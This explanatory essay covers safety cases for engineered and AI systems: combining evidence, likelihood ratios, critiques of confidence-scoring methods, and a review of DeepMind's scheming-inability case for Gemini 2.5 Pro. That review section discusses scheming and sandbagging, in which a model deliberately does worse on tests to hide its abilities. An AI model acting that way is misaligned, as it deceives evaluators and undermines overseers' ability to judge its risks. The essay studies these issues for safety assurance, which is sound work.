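A safety case can combine a proof, test results and engineers' opinions, which would be hard to compare directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim that is either true or false, evidence consisting of facts that people can trust, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

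The claim that a signal will wrongly show "go" at most once in 100 million hours needs several kinds of evidence. A proof might show that the software never orders "go" when its sensors report a train on the line. Tests and service records might show how often the sensors miss a train. Other records might show that the version on the railway is the one the engineers proved correct. Each kind of evidence covers a different way the signal could fail, so a stronger proof can't make up for sensors that miss trains too often.

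Doubts about such a chain of statements can add up. If the claim depends on four statements and the engineers have a 2 per cent doubt about each, the probability that all four are true lies between 92 and 98 per cent. It is 92 per cent if at most one of the statements can be false, and 98 per cent if they are either all true or all false.

Engineers can reduce the doubt by supporting the claim with a second leg, a separate argument that would be enough by itself. For example, the signal might also have a simple mechanical device that holds it at "stop" while a train is on the line. If there is a 5 per cent doubt about each leg and the doubts are independent, the probability that both legs fail is 0.25 per cent. But if the same mistake would undermine both, that probability could be as high as 5 per cent.

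Likelihood ratios have the same problem. Suppose the railway company has two favourable reports on the fault-finding program, one from the vendor and one from a consultant. Each report is five times as probable if the program works as if it doesn't. The combined likelihood ratio is

$$LR(E_1, E_2) = LR(E_1) \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{works})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{does not work})} .$$

If the reports are independent, the second factor is also 5 and their product is 25. Even odds that the program works become 25 to 1, which is enough for the company to stop its manual reviews.

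Now suppose that the vendor and the consultant ran the program on the same test suite. If the suite contains mostly faults that the program is good at finding, both reports are wrong for the same reason. Once the vendor had got a good result, the consultant was very likely to get one too, perhaps with a probability of 95 per cent if the program works and 90 per cent if it doesn't. The second report then multiplies the odds by only 1.06, which brings them to 5.3 to 1. Those odds would still justify requiring the program, but not relying on it.

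There is good reason to choose a second source of evidence that differs from the first. A mediocre test on new software could add more to the evidence than another excellent report on the old suite. Using different people is not enough. Knight and Leveson found that programmers who had not talked to each other made similar mistakes.

### Can confidence be calculated?

DO-178C, the successor to the aircraft standard DO-178B, requires developers to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, according to Rushby (2017). It requires independence for 33 of the objectives at level A and 5 at level D. Rushby argues that if meeting all 71 makes a compelling case, the cases at lower levels must be less compelling, and we need some measure of how much less. This is one reason people have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves.

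Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined twelve proposed methods. In most of them, an analyst rates each piece of evidence and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the main claim. The usual support for a method was one worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce.

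One of their examples concerns a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence that engineers had dealt with all of them, the method gave the safety claim a score of 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on one hazard from good to very bad, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they next relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, even though this changed nothing about the system or what anyone knew about it.

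A system is safe only if engineers have dealt with every hazard, so the probability that it is safe can't be higher than the probability that they have dealt with the hazard they are least likely to have dealt with, however the others are grouped. But the method let good evidence on some hazards make up for bad evidence on another. In a different method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

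Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof is on the people who propose a method. To show that these are extreme cases and that the methods usually work, those people would need to study how typical analysts use the methods on typical arguments. Somebody has to decide anyway, which is a reason to prefer an imperfect number to none, but people may trust such a number too much, as they may with forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

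Their criticism is convincing for methods that reduce a whole safety case to one score. They do not claim that probability theory itself is wrong, and rough calculations can still show which doubts matter. The railway company can ignore whether its two reports are worth 5.3 or 6, because it only needs to know whether they are worth more than 20. Asking where the test suite came from may be enough to settle that.

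### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A recent review tried this kind of weighing on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company said that a model would need both to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation to cause such harm. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks meant to reveal these abilities and concluded that the model did not have enough of them to be dangerous.

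*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument that took about four person-months. Two of the six reviewers weighed the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They considered separately whether the tasks measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether it would also do badly in real use.

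They decided not to report numbers in their main account because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More exact arithmetic also would not resolve the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measured and whether the results applied outside them. They instead used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral evidence, and disconfirmation.

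| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stealth | Understanding its situation |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reliably show the ability on these tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". This fits what Graydon and Holloway found. The gap between the table's rows is the most useful result, because a decision to deploy the model depends on the lower row.

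When evidence is graded in words, one reader may take "moderate" to mean a likelihood ratio of 3 and another 30, so nobody can tell whether two moderate results are enough for a decision. Giving a rough range of likelihood ratios for each grade would expose such differences without implying an exact value.

The DeepMind argument also shows how two legs can share a weakness. If scheming requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect, so the two sets of tests support separate legs. But Barrett and colleagues objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model might hide both abilities, and then both legs would fail.

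The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias in the other direction. They had little contact with the developer and did not know whether it had used the safety case to make a real decision. Their grades are therefore a critical outside opinion, and the developer might have been able to answer some of their objections with unpublished evidence.

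### Precaution or proof?

People who agree about the quality of the evidence can still disagree about what to do while it is poor. Some think demanding trials would block sensible precautions whose mechanism is well understood. A radiotherapy machine, for example, may have a mechanical interlock that limits the strength of its beam. Engineers can see why this prevents an overdose and can test it on the machine. Waiting for a trial that compared hospitals with and without interlocks would put patients at risk and teach engineers very little.

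Others reply that unproven techniques use up effort and give false assurance. Safety cases are a good example. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that there is little evidence about whether safety cases make systems safer. Money spent on safety cases probably comes out of other safety work. If a safety case prevents two accidents but replaces testing that would have prevented three, it has made the system more dangerous.

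Overestimating a safety technique can do more damage than wasting effort on it. Suppose a company believes a new filter stops 90 per cent of an AI model's dangerous answers, and therefore lets the model handle five times as many risky requests. If the company is right, the number of dangerous answers that reach users will halve. If the filter stops only 30 per cent, the number will rise to 3.5 times what it was.

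Habli and colleagues say there are many good reasons to think safety cases might help, even without systematic studies, and they do not conclude that companies should give them up. They compare the question to the debate over face coverings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trials of safety cases are hard to run, since few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice in different ways.

But safety cases could plausibly do harm as well. Writing one may help engineers understand their system better, but it may also make them look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. An understood mechanism is therefore a strong argument for an interlock, where engineers can test every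 step between the device and the patient. It is a much weaker argument for a technique that works by changing how people think, because nobody knows whether the benefit or the harm is larger.

A company can resolve much of the dispute by deciding separately whether to use a precaution and whether to rely on it. The company in the example could install the filter straight away because the mechanism is plausible, but allow no extra risky requests until it has measured how many dangerous answers the filter stops. This protects the company from false assurance but doesn't answer the objection about wasted effort, so it should still compare an expensive precaution with the best other use of the money. Habli and colleagues similarly say that the question is whether, where and when safety cases are better than the alternatives, not whether they work.

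A company that relies on a technique should write down what would make it change its mind. The National Research Council describes a protection system that may fail once in 1,000 demands and is assumed to face no more than 10 demands a year, which means about one failure in a century. If the system actually faces 200 demands a year, it will fail about once every five years, and the council would take it out of service or protect it in some other way until engineers had re-examined the case.

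A safety case for an AI system can become invalid quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that belongs to another company, which may update it without notice. The application's owner should repeat the most important tests after every update, and return to the earlier safeguards until the results are available.
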